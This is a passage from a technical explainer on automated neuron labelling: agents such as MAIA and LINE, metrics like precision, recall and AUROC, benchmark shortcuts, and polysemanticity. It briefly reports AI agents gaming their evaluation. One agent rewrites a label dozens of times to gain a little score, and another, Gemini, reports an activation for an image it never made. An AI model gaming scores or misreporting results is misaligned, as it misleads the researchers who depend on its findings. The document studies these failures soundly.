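MAIA clearly beats MILAN, but it barely beats CLIP-Dissect on the matching images. If a label is good, the neuron's activation should also be low on unrelated images, and CLIP-Dissect does better on this test. The gap in activation between matching and unrelated images is 2.23 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.17 for MAIA on ResNet-152, and 1.81 for CLIP-Dissect and 1.66 for MAIA on CLIP. A method that takes a fraction of a second per neuron therefore did about as well as the agent on these two networks.

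On the third network, a vision transformer called DINO, MAIA did much better. Its matching images had an average activation of 1.93, compared with 1.03 for MILAN and 0.44 for CLIP-Dissect. Most of its lead over CLIP-Dissect came from one of the six layers tested, where MAIA averaged 6.31 and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.81.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also gave people a label and four sets of real images, and asked which set activated the neuron. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On ResNet-152, people chose correctly 78.5% of the time with MAIA's labels, 85.5% with the experts' and 66.0% with MILAN's. On DINO, the figures were 67.4%, 81.2% and 48.0%. The experts' labels therefore helped people more than MAIA's on this test, although judges had slightly preferred MAIA's for the simpler synthetic neurons. Experts typically needed only seven rounds of experiments per neuron, but as many as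 39 for the hardest.

### How MAIA's experiments go wrong

MAIA's experiments depend on images that its tools don't always produce correctly. Its image editor sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. Its image generator had trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag. If the image still contains a flag, MAIA may wrongly conclude that the neuron fires without one. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore told MAIA to replace objects instead of removing them, which helped but didn't solve the problem.

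Using DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion improved MAIA's labels. Some of this gain may have come from the test, which also used DALL-E 3 images. The agent did worse when it could use only real images or only generated ones, which suggests that the stored examples are still a useful starting point.

The agent also shows confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and not look for evidence against it. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any of the real images. It then stopped and wrote an overly specific label based on that one picture, without testing a more general one. This may be partly because the agent is instructed to update its hypotheses only when an image produces a higher activation than before. That instruction directs its attention to the strongest response and away from failed predictions, which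 are often more informative. The second copy of GPT-4V is meant to reduce the bias, since it describes the images without being told which hypothesis the agent favours.

Weaker models had more basic problems. When Rott Shaham and colleagues tried Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, it once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated. Both Gemini and an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, often copied the examples in the instructions instead of designing new tests.

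Later projects have replaced GPT-4V. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools but can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its agent can reuse results from earlier programs more freely. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a shortened version of MAIA on local models and prompts the agent to conclude after 25 rounds, which also limits the cost. The 2024 results are therefore better evidence of how well the experiments were designed than of how well a current model would carry them out.

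### How LINE revises its labels

LINE, described earlier as a way to find labels missing from a fixed list, uses a much simpler loop. Its language model can choose only the next label to test, not the type of experiment.

LINE starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names. Five are the classes whose real images activate the neuron most, and five are random, to encourage a wider search. In each of ten rounds, Llama 3.1 8B uses the scoreboard to suggest a new label. Stable Diffusion XL generates five pictures of it with varying angles and lighting, and the neuron's average activation on them is the label's score. At the end, the language model tries to summarise the three best labels in one phrase. LINE scores this phrase too, then returns the label with the highest score.

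Zaigrajew and colleagues show every round for the weightlifting neuron. Some of the results were:

| Stage | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | pool table | 0.88 |
| Starting list | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Round 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| Round 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| Round 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| Round 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| Round 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

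After "flat surface" failed, the language model linked dumbbells and barbells to weights and produced the winning label in the third round. None of the later suggestions scored close to it. Three of the ten rounds were wasted on labels already in the starting list. The search also never returned to pool tables, even though they had the second-highest score. If the neuron responds to both pool tables and weightlifting, the final label describes only one of the two.

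Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 neurons from each network. The first four rows of the table use generated pictures, as in the CoSy test described earlier. For the last four rows, which use real images, SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, scores how well each image matches the label, and the result is the correlation between those scores and the neuron's activations.

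| Test and network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, ResNet-18 trained on Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, ResNet-50 trained on Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Correlation, ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
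| Correlation, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| Correlation, ResNet-18 trained on Places365 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| Correlation, ResNet-50 trained on Places365 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

LINE wins every comparison on generated pictures, but this test suits it unusually well. LINE picks the label whose pictures activate the neuron most, and the test checks whether pictures of that label, made by the same image generator, activate the neuron. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator from the test's, its average AUROC across all their networks fell from 0.95 to 0.93, well above the best competitor's 0.84. On real images, Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE on both networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. Even the highest correlation explains less than 1% of the variance in activations.

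It is also unclear how much the repeated revision adds. A version of LINE that took the best label from its starting scoreboard averaged an AUROC of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.045. Ten rounds of revision and a summary raised these to 0.95 and 0.047. Much of LINE's advantage over the other methods therefore comes from testing a few good candidate labels on generated pictures before the language model suggests any.

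### Goodfire's descriptions of language-model neurons

An agent experimenting on a language model can write the test inputs itself, so it needs no image generator. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire used research agents to describe MLP neurons in Alibaba's language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They concentrated on strong activations, which they found account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's output. They reported three main measures of how good the descriptions were.

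The first is a form of detection, in which a judge model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. This shows that the descriptions are informative, but random text makes the test easy. Suppose a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado. A random passage is unlikely to mention any American state, so the label "American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado". Testing on passages about Utah or Wyoming would show which label is more accurate.

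An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 passages activate the neuron, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both activating and non-activating passages would select 95 of the 100, but also 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 selected passages, or 16%, would activate the neuron.

The second measure is closer to OpenAI's ablation scoring. Ablating a neuron, which means removing its contribution, makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers put back activations simulated from the description and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

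share recovered = damage repaired by the simulated activations / most damage that could be repaired

For strong activations, the result was 73% of the repairable damage, which may be less than 73% of the total. If ablation did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were repairable, the description would repair about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total. The measure also isn't comparable with a correlation of 0.73, because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model more, whereas correlation treats errors of the same size equally wherever they occur.

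For the third measure, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description based only on a coincidence in the stored examples would be unlikely to do this, so the result is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete, because one that covered only one of a neuron's triggers could still produce a record activation. Text packed with that trigger may also be very different from the model's usual input.

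### Whether the agent improves on a single pass

None of those three figures shows how much the experiments contributed. Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating interpretability with agents* compared an agent directly with a single-pass method, although it used SAE features, not neurons. The single-pass method was Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labelling features and scoring the labels. The agent could test invented sentences, sample weaker activations and amplify a feature to see its effect on the model's output. Both the agent and Delphi used Claude Haiku 4.5.

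Across 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% and Delphi's averaged 83.8% on a score that combines detection, fuzzing and the embedding test. The agent often tried to raise its score instead of learning more about the feature. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times to gain 2 percentage points. In several runs, it found a correct label partway through and replaced it with a worse one. It also forgot early findings in long runs, so Parkhamchuk and Payne gave it a way to save notes, which helped.

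The scoring method may be part of the reason. Human experts who could use similar tools averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's label, "so far", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were more accurate, but that the qualifications in them led the scoring model to make mistakes. The experts wrote their labels to meet the researchers' own criteria, so this judgement isn't independent. Still, an agent that can see its score will learn to write whatever the scorer rewards. The agent rarely used the tool for amplifying features, because describing a feature's output earned no extra points.

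The agent did better on some of the features that Delphi had got wrong. For example, Delphi had labelled one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. This suggests using an agent only to repair labels that have failed a test.

### When an agent is worth the cost

LINE takes between 381 and 534 seconds per neuron on a modern data-centre GPU, and spends 88% of that time generating images. At its rate for ResNet-50, LINE would need roughly 445 hours to label the 3,904 neurons that CLIP-Dissect labels in about 4 minutes. That is more than three times as long as a person would need at two minutes per neuron, though many GPUs can share the work.

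For language models, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, labelling all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost between $179,000 and $780,000, even with one label for both poles. A newer, cheaper model would reduce this, but it would also reduce the cost of a single pass. Agents can also be much cheaper, like the one described earlier, which cost $0.0061 per feature.

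These costs rule out the slower agents for a first search through a whole network, and the evidence that they produce better labels is too mixed to justify using them there. They make more sense for a few dozen neurons that already matter for another reason, such as a large effect on the model's output. Even at $1.70 each, labelling 50 neurons would cost $85. An agent is most likely to help when the stored examples don't settle a specific question, such as whether a neuron responds to the plane or to the sky, and the tools can produce an input to test it. An ordinary image generator may not be able to produce suitable medical or satellite images.

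The final label needs a test the agent hasn't seen, ideally one that includes near misses. The record of the experiments is also worth keeping, because it can reveal gaps that the label alone doesn't. For example, a researcher who reads that the agent tried only one underwater picture can run a few more in minutes.

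## Testing whether a description is right

A label that describes when a neuron fires can be wrong because it leaves out inputs that activate the neuron or because it covers inputs that don't. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate both errors with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imagined neuron that fires only on pets.

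The label "dog" covers two of the three pictures that activate the neuron, so its recall is 0.67. Both pictures it covers activate the neuron, so its precision is 1. The label "animal" covers all three pets, which gives it a recall of 1, but it also covers three pictures that leave the neuron silent, so its precision is only 0.5. "Pet" gets 1 on both. In general,

recall = inputs that the label covers and that activate the neuron / all inputs that activate the neuron

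precision = inputs that the label covers and that activate the neuron / all inputs that the label covers

Some papers swap the two names because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, rather than the label as a prediction about the neuron. Anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check which convention each uses.

A label also has to hold on inputs that the explainer has not seen. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, resets its random seed before it draws the explainer's examples and again before it draws the test examples, so the explainer had already read 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. Even without this overlap, a label that holds on one corpus may not hold on another, as the experiments with different corpora showed.

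### Two labels for one neuron

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 images. Label A covers 50 of the 100 and nothing else. Label B covers all 100, along with 900 images on which the neuron doesn't fire.

| Measure | Label A | Label B | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.10 | A |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | A |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.30 | A |
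| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.95 | B |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.55 | A |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.91 | A |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which for label B is 0.2 / 1.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the firing images that the label covers, and the silent images that it leaves out. For label B these are 100 of 100 and 9,000 of 9,900. The correlation treats both the neuron and the label as lists of ones and zeros. For label A it is

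(50 × 9,900 − 0 × 50) / √(50 × 9,950 × 100 × 9,900) = 0.71

where the top line multiplies the two kinds of correct answer and subtracts the product of the two kinds of error.

F1 and balanced accuracy differ because they compare label B's 900 false alarms with different totals. The false alarms make up 90% of the images that label B covers, but only 9% of the images on which the neuron does not fire. When a neuron fires rarely, this second group of images is so large that even a very sloppy label scores well on balanced accuracy.

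Which label is better depends on the purpose. When label B predicts that the neuron will fire, it is wrong nine times out of ten, while label A would lead a reader to expect only half of the effects of switching the neuron off. Reporting precision and recall separately is therefore more useful than any single summary. Plain accuracy is the least useful measure here, since a label that covers nothing would score 0.99, higher than label B.

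When a detection test contains equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, its score is a balanced accuracy. In the example, label B would get about 0.95 and label A 0.75 with a perfect scorer.

A small sample of random non-activating passages is also weak evidence that a label rarely causes false alarms. If a label causes none on 100 such passages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For a neuron that fires on 1% of passages, a 3% rate would mean about three false alarms for every correct hit.

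### A common form for the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues show that most tests of neuron labels compare two lists, even though the tests look very different. The list *a* holds the neuron's activation on each input, and the list *c* holds a number for how strongly the labelled concept is present in each input. Each of these tests is a function *s*(*a*, *c*). The researcher chooses the function, the source of the concept values, the size of the units (whole images, pixels or tokens), and the dataset.

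| Test | Source of the concept values | Units | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Human outlines | Pixels | IoU |
| Ratings of top-activating images | Paid raters | Whole images | Roughly recall |
| OpenAI's simulation | GPT-4's predictions | Tokens | Correlation on top and random excerpts |
| Huang and colleagues' test | Generated sentences and a model's judgements | Words and phrases | F1 |
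| CoSy | The prompts given to an image generator | Whole images | AUROC and difference in means |

The second row covers most of the human studies of vision labels, including the ratings for CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. The raters see only strongly activating images, so they would rate "animal" as highly as "pet" for a neuron that responds only to pets.

The framework applies to labels that describe when a neuron fires. It doesn't cover labels that describe the neuron's effect on the output, or tests that compare a label with a "correct" description written by a person. Oikarinen and colleagues consider such tests unreliable because a neuron may not have a single correct description.

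### Two sanity checks

With the tests in a common form, Oikarinen and colleagues could ask which functions are any good. They start with the correct concept list for a neuron and damage it in two ways:

- The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 in the list to 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The Extra Labels Test turns randomly chosen zeros into ones until the list has twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad.

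Either change should lower the score. A function passes only if its score falls by more than 0.1% of its full range for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The researchers ran the checks on real neurons and other units from vision and language models, and on ideal neurons whose activations match a concept exactly. The table shows some of the results for the real neurons and units.

| Function | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were added | Passed overall |
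|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| AUROC, as INVERT and CoSy use it | 53% | 100% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | No |
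| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |

AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at each threshold for counting a concept as present. Of the 18 functions tested, only the first five in the table passed. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (IoU + 1).

The failures come mainly from rare concepts. Suppose a perfect label is broadened to cover twice as many inputs, and all the added inputs are false alarms. If the neuron fires on a share *f* of inputs, balanced accuracy falls by only *f* / (2(1 − *f*)). The fall is about 0.005 for a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs. For one that fires on 0.1%, it is about 0.0005, which is too small for the test to count. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases.

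AUROC has the opposite weakness. Applying the Missing Labels Test to a perfect label produces Label A from the earlier example, which still has an AUROC of 0.997.

OpenAI's way of sampling excerpts makes correlation fail tests it would otherwise pass, because the extra weight on strong activations makes it behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in OpenAI's best-scoring labels. Sampling more of the strong activations is harmless if the calculation then gives each of them less weight, but OpenAI's score doesn't make this correction.

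The results were almost the same when the researchers replaced the randomly extended concept with a real broader category, which may be more like a real explainer's mistakes than random changes to a list are. Passing shows only that a function can detect two kinds of error. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can change the score a great deal.

A second experiment used neurons with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's last layer. The researchers used each metric to score every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label, then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, with 1 being perfect. Correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and F1 0.81. Recall got 0.67, and correlation computed on top-activating and random inputs got 0.66. Last-layer neurons may not be typical of hidden ones, so this ranking of metrics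 is weaker evidence than the sanity checks.

### Asking people about more than the top images

Correlation needs a concept value for every image. Paying people to rate every image in a typical dataset three times would cost about $600 per label. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) made such a study affordable by solving two problems in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also titled *Beyond Top Activations*).

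The first is that a small random sample may contain no image of a rare concept. The researchers therefore pick images with a probability roughly proportional to

| standardised activation × standardised concept score |

where the concept score is a rough guess from SigLIP, the model similar to CLIP. These are the images that affect the correlation most. An image that is 20 times as likely to appear as under random sampling then counts for a twentieth as much, which keeps the estimate fair. This needs about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

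The second problem is careless answers from the paid raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, a single rater with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. A majority vote among three raters can still be unreliable. If two of the three report this concept in an image, Bayes' rule gives only a 6% chance that it is there. If all three report it, the chance is 75%. The researchers use this probability as the concept value instead of the majority's answer, so they need about a fifth as many ratings.

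The best labels overall in the study came from Linear Explanations, a method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. They beat labels from newer methods based on language models, including Describe-and-Dissect. A different kind of label had won the earlier ratings of top images. The study's result warrants some caution because two of the study's authors devised Linear Explanations, and a weighted sum is well suited to a test of correlation.

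### Testing vision labels with generated pictures

CoSy, a test by Kopf and colleagues, uses generated pictures of a label and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. It has two formulas for making this comparison.

One formula is AUROC, the share of all pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the control photograph does. If three generated pictures get activations of 6, 5 and 2 and two photographs get 3 and 1, the generated picture wins five of the six pairs, for a score of 0.83. The other formula is the difference in mean activation:

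(mean on generated pictures − mean on control photographs) / standard deviation on control photographs

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, whose correct labels are known. The correct labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels got 0.44 to 0.49. The classifiers responded to generated pictures much as they did to real photographs of the same class, though slightly more strongly. Prompts that asked for a close-up worked well for objects, while a plain "photo of" was better for scenes.

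The best labelling method sometimes depends on which of the two formulas is used. In one layer of ResNet-50, INVERT's labels had a slightly higher AUROC than CLIP-Dissect's (0.96 against 0.95), but CLIP-Dissect's had the larger difference in means (4.98 against 4.62). INVERT chooses its labels by AUROC, which probably raises its AUROC scores. Scores for all methods were generally lower in early layers, perhaps because the patterns there are hard to put into words.

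Comparing right labels with random ones is an easy check, and it doesn't show whether CoSy can distinguish a right label from one that is too narrow. The results of the Missing Labels Test suggest that it mostly can't. If a neuron responds to all dogs but is labelled "poodle", pictures of poodles will activate it strongly and the label will get an excellent score.

There is still a good reason to use AUROC here. The control photographs may include some dogs or even poodles, which the calculation counts as images without the concept. A function sensitive to missing labels would give the description a lower score because of these omissions in the data. CoSy is therefore best understood as a test of precision that needs a separate test of recall.

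Results for LINE, the method that revises its labels over ten rounds, show this blind spot. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried describing each neuron with its three best labels instead of one. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the CoSy AUROC, which is measured on generated pictures, rose only from 0.97 to 0.98, while the correlation with activations on real images rose from 0.057 to 0.097. The longer descriptions evidently captured more of what the neurons respond to. The CoSy scores were also only weakly related to the correlations across neurons.

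Another test removes the labelled object from a real photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues had an image-editing model delete a volcano from pictures that activated one neuron and a steam train from pictures that activated another, and both activations fell almost to zero. This is direct evidence that the activations depend on those objects, provided the edits change nothing else. The editing model made some of the same mistakes as MAIA's, so someone has to check each edited image.

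### Functions with known answers

Another approach is to test the explainer on functions whose correct descriptions are already known. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of such functions, called FIND. The functions work on numbers or text and resemble parts of trained networks. The explainer has access to a function's outputs but not its inner workings. Some functions include complications such as noise, or a small region where the usual rule doesn't hold.

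Suppose a function doubles every number except those between 10 and 12, for which it returns zero. The description "doubles its input" is right for almost every number, and an explainer that tests only 1, 5, 20 and 100 will miss the exception. Schwettmann and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in language-model agents that could choose their own test inputs. The agents sometimes worked out a function's structure by forming hypotheses and running experiments, but they tended to describe its overall behaviour and miss local details.

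Like OpenAI's neuron puzzles and the synthetic neurons used to test MAIA, FIND isolates the explainer's mistakes. It also shares their main limitation, since success on functions that people could describe is little evidence of how well an explainer handles neurons that nobody can describe.

### High scores without reading the label

Even a sound metric can produce misleading scores if the test items give away the answer. In October 2026, Chen showed that several public pipelines build items with this flaw.

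The clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a website that stores labels for neurons and SAE features, and their test results. In its fuzzing tests, some tokens in a passage are marked, and a language model judges whether the label fits them. For the SAE features of GPT-2 small that Chen studied, each activating passage is 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of these passages. The ninth token is therefore almost always marked. In non-activating passages, software marks the same positions every time, and almost never the ninth token.

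Chen wrote a one-line rule that outputs "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label or the words of the passage. Over 1,001 stored test runs on 500 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models given the labels averaged 0.838. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, because non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

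Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in non-activating passages were instead at random positions, the first rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions.

Chen examined OpenAI's data on 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Each neuron's file lists its five top-activating excerpts first, then the random ones. Using only this order, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulation using the labels.

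GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this shortcut. The result shows how much of the score depends on telling active excerpts from inactive ones, without any idea of which tokens activate the neuron. Chen separates the two abilities with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpt averages. The factor η ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the variation in the real activations is between excerpts rather than within them. The factor η̂ is the same measure for the predictions. Suppose r_w is 0.1, r_b is 0.8, η is 0.6 and η̂ is 0.8. The total is 0.05 + 0.38 = 0.43, which is a respectable score even though the simulator is nearly useless at picking out tokens within an excerpt.

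A scorer can also learn such shortcuts. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages for 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature, then tested it on 100 new features. With labels, it reached a correlation of 0.526. The same model trained with blank labels reached 0.438, 83% of that. Blanking the labels only at test time would have hidden this, because the model trained with labels then kept just 12% of its score. Its training included no blank labels, so it did far worse on them than the model trained with blanks.

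It is less clear that these shortcuts have distorted published comparisons. Among the stored items for 50 features, the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 for each language model: 11 activating passages with no mark on that token and 5 non-activating passages with one. The models rarely made those mistakes. Chen also used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to score 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on natural text cut at random points. The average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the natural text, though the passages also differed in length and in the share that activated the feature. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. These results therefore cast more doubt on the size of published scores than on the rankings based on them.

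A drop in score when the labels are shuffled can still show that a scorer uses them. On the natural text, Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.194 when given the right labels and 0.019 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. The best rule based on a fixed position scored 0.015. On OpenAI's neurons, shuffling the labels lowered Jev's score from 0.197 to 0.017.

A published score should therefore come with two others computed on the same items. One is the score of the best rule that ignores the label, which shows how much of the published score can be reached without a label. The other is the scorer's own score with shuffled labels, which shows whether the scorer uses the label it receives. Jev passed the shuffled-label test on OpenAI's neurons but still scored below the rule based on the order of the excerpts, so neither control can replace the other.

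### Checking a published label

Someone who wants to rely on a published label can start with five questions.

1. Which data did the test use? The explainer should not have seen any of the test inputs. If the label is supposed to hold on other kinds of text or images, the test needs to include them.
2. What does the metric measure? Precision and recall, given separately, are the most informative. Correlation, F1, IoU and AUPRC are reasonable summaries, while a high recall, AUROC or balanced accuracy needs a second measure beside it. A correlation on top and random excerpts needs a correction for the sampling.
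3. Which inputs served as negatives? Random ones are suitable for estimating the rate of false alarms, but it takes thousands of them if the neuron fires rarely. Near misses, such as a plane in a hangar for the label "planes in the sky", show whether the label is too broad. Negatives should also have the same length, layout and marks as the positives.
4. How well does a scorer do without the explanation? If the publisher gives no such baseline, a quick substitute is to rerun the test with labels shuffled among neurons and to try a few simple rules based on position, order or the number of marks.
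5. What did people check? Ratings of the top-activating examples leave out most of what can go wrong. A better check gives a person the label and a mixture of strong, weak and non-activating inputs, hides the activations, and asks which inputs the label covers.

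## Neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things

Sometimes no short label for a neuron passes these tests. Suppose a neuron in a language model fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, 60 about trains and 40 about caterpillars. The label "trains" misses 40% of the firings. A label broad enough for both, such as "things that move", also covers many passages on which the neuron doesn't fire. Either the neuron needs two labels, or someone has to work out what trains and caterpillars have in common. Researchers have tried both approaches, and in late 2026 they still disagreed about how many neurons really have several meanings.

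### Writing several labels for one neuron

The simplest way to get several labels for a neuron is to group its activating examples before the explainer labels them. PRISM, a method for language models that Kopf and colleagues published in 2025, takes passages from the upper end of the neuron's activation range. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and PRISM groups passages with similar lists. A language model then labels each group separately. For the neuron above, one group would contain the trains and another the caterpillars. If the labels are all nearly the same, the neuron probably has a single theme.

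Writing several labels costs less than it might seem. In the earlier formula, one label costs p(I + E) + qO, where I, E and O are the tokens in the instructions, the evidence and the label. Splitting the same evidence into k groups costs

p(kI + E) + kqO

because each call repeats the instructions but reads only its own share of the passages.

The grouping can be wrong when it is based on the topic of a passage instead of what made the neuron fire. A neuron that fires on the word "cup" might have top examples about recipes, football and medicine. An embedding model would probably put these in three groups, and the explainer would write three labels for a neuron that responds to one word.

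*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) avoids this by comparing examples using the model's own internal state and weights. A neuron's weighted sum shows how strongly it fired, and the separate products in that sum show which inputs made it fire. Here is an invented neuron with the weights 2, 2 and 1.

| Token | Running state | Products with the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
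| train | (3, 0, 1) | (6, 0, 1) | 7 |
| tram | (2.5, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 1) | 6 |
| caterpillar | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 6, 1) | 7 |

"Train" and "caterpillar" have the same total, but the cosine similarity between their products is only 0.03, compared with almost 1 for "train" and "tram". Grouping by products would therefore put "train" with "tram" rather than with "caterpillar". It would also keep the recipes and football matches together if the word "cup" drives the neuron in the same way in both.

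A fair test of several labels measures precision for each label and recall for all of them together. "Trains" has a recall of only 0.6 when tested alone on all the neuron's firings, even though it describes its own group perfectly. Adding labels cannot lower the combined recall, so a method that writes five labels has an advantage over one that writes one, much as longer formulas did in Mu and Andreas's work. A useful comparison would also give the rival method five attempts, or show that the extra labels don't add too many false alarms.

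### Why researchers turned to learned features

If most neurons respond to unrelated things, longer lists of labels are a poor solution. A list would show what a neuron responds to, but not which of those things made it fire on a given occasion. Many researchers concluded that they needed to label a different unit, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1. Besides the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which information from a car neuron seemed to spread across several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They took this as a sign that the network was storing information about cars in whichever neurons had room for it.

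Anthropic's researchers then showed that superposition can happen in principle. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the experiment, in which they trained a tiny network to compress 400 features into 30 neurons and then recover them. The network kept about one feature per neuron and dropped the rest when features were common, but it represented many more when they were rare.

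For example, a network with two neurons can represent five features by giving each one a direction in the plane, 72 degrees from the next, like the corners of a pentagon. It reads a feature back by measuring how far the two neurons' activations point in that feature's direction.

| Features present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
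| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the network ignores readings of 0.31 or less, it recovers A correctly when A appears alone. When A and C appear together, it misses both and detects B, which isn't present. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, A and C appear together in only one input in 10,000. Both neurons in this network are polysemantic. The first, which lies along the direction of A, has activations of 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features.

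*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. It studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 on a human rater's scale of 0 to 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer scored 12.

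This was strong evidence that the features were easier to describe, but weaker evidence that they were the model's real building blocks. SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also score well on common measures, so a good score doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

### A V shape in place of cats and cars

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped find the original examples and had started OpenAI's project to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He claims that most neurons have a main function, and that poor tools, poor descriptions and flaws in early networks made them look arbitrary.

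He now describes the cat-and-car neuron as detecting V shapes. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it doesn't fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

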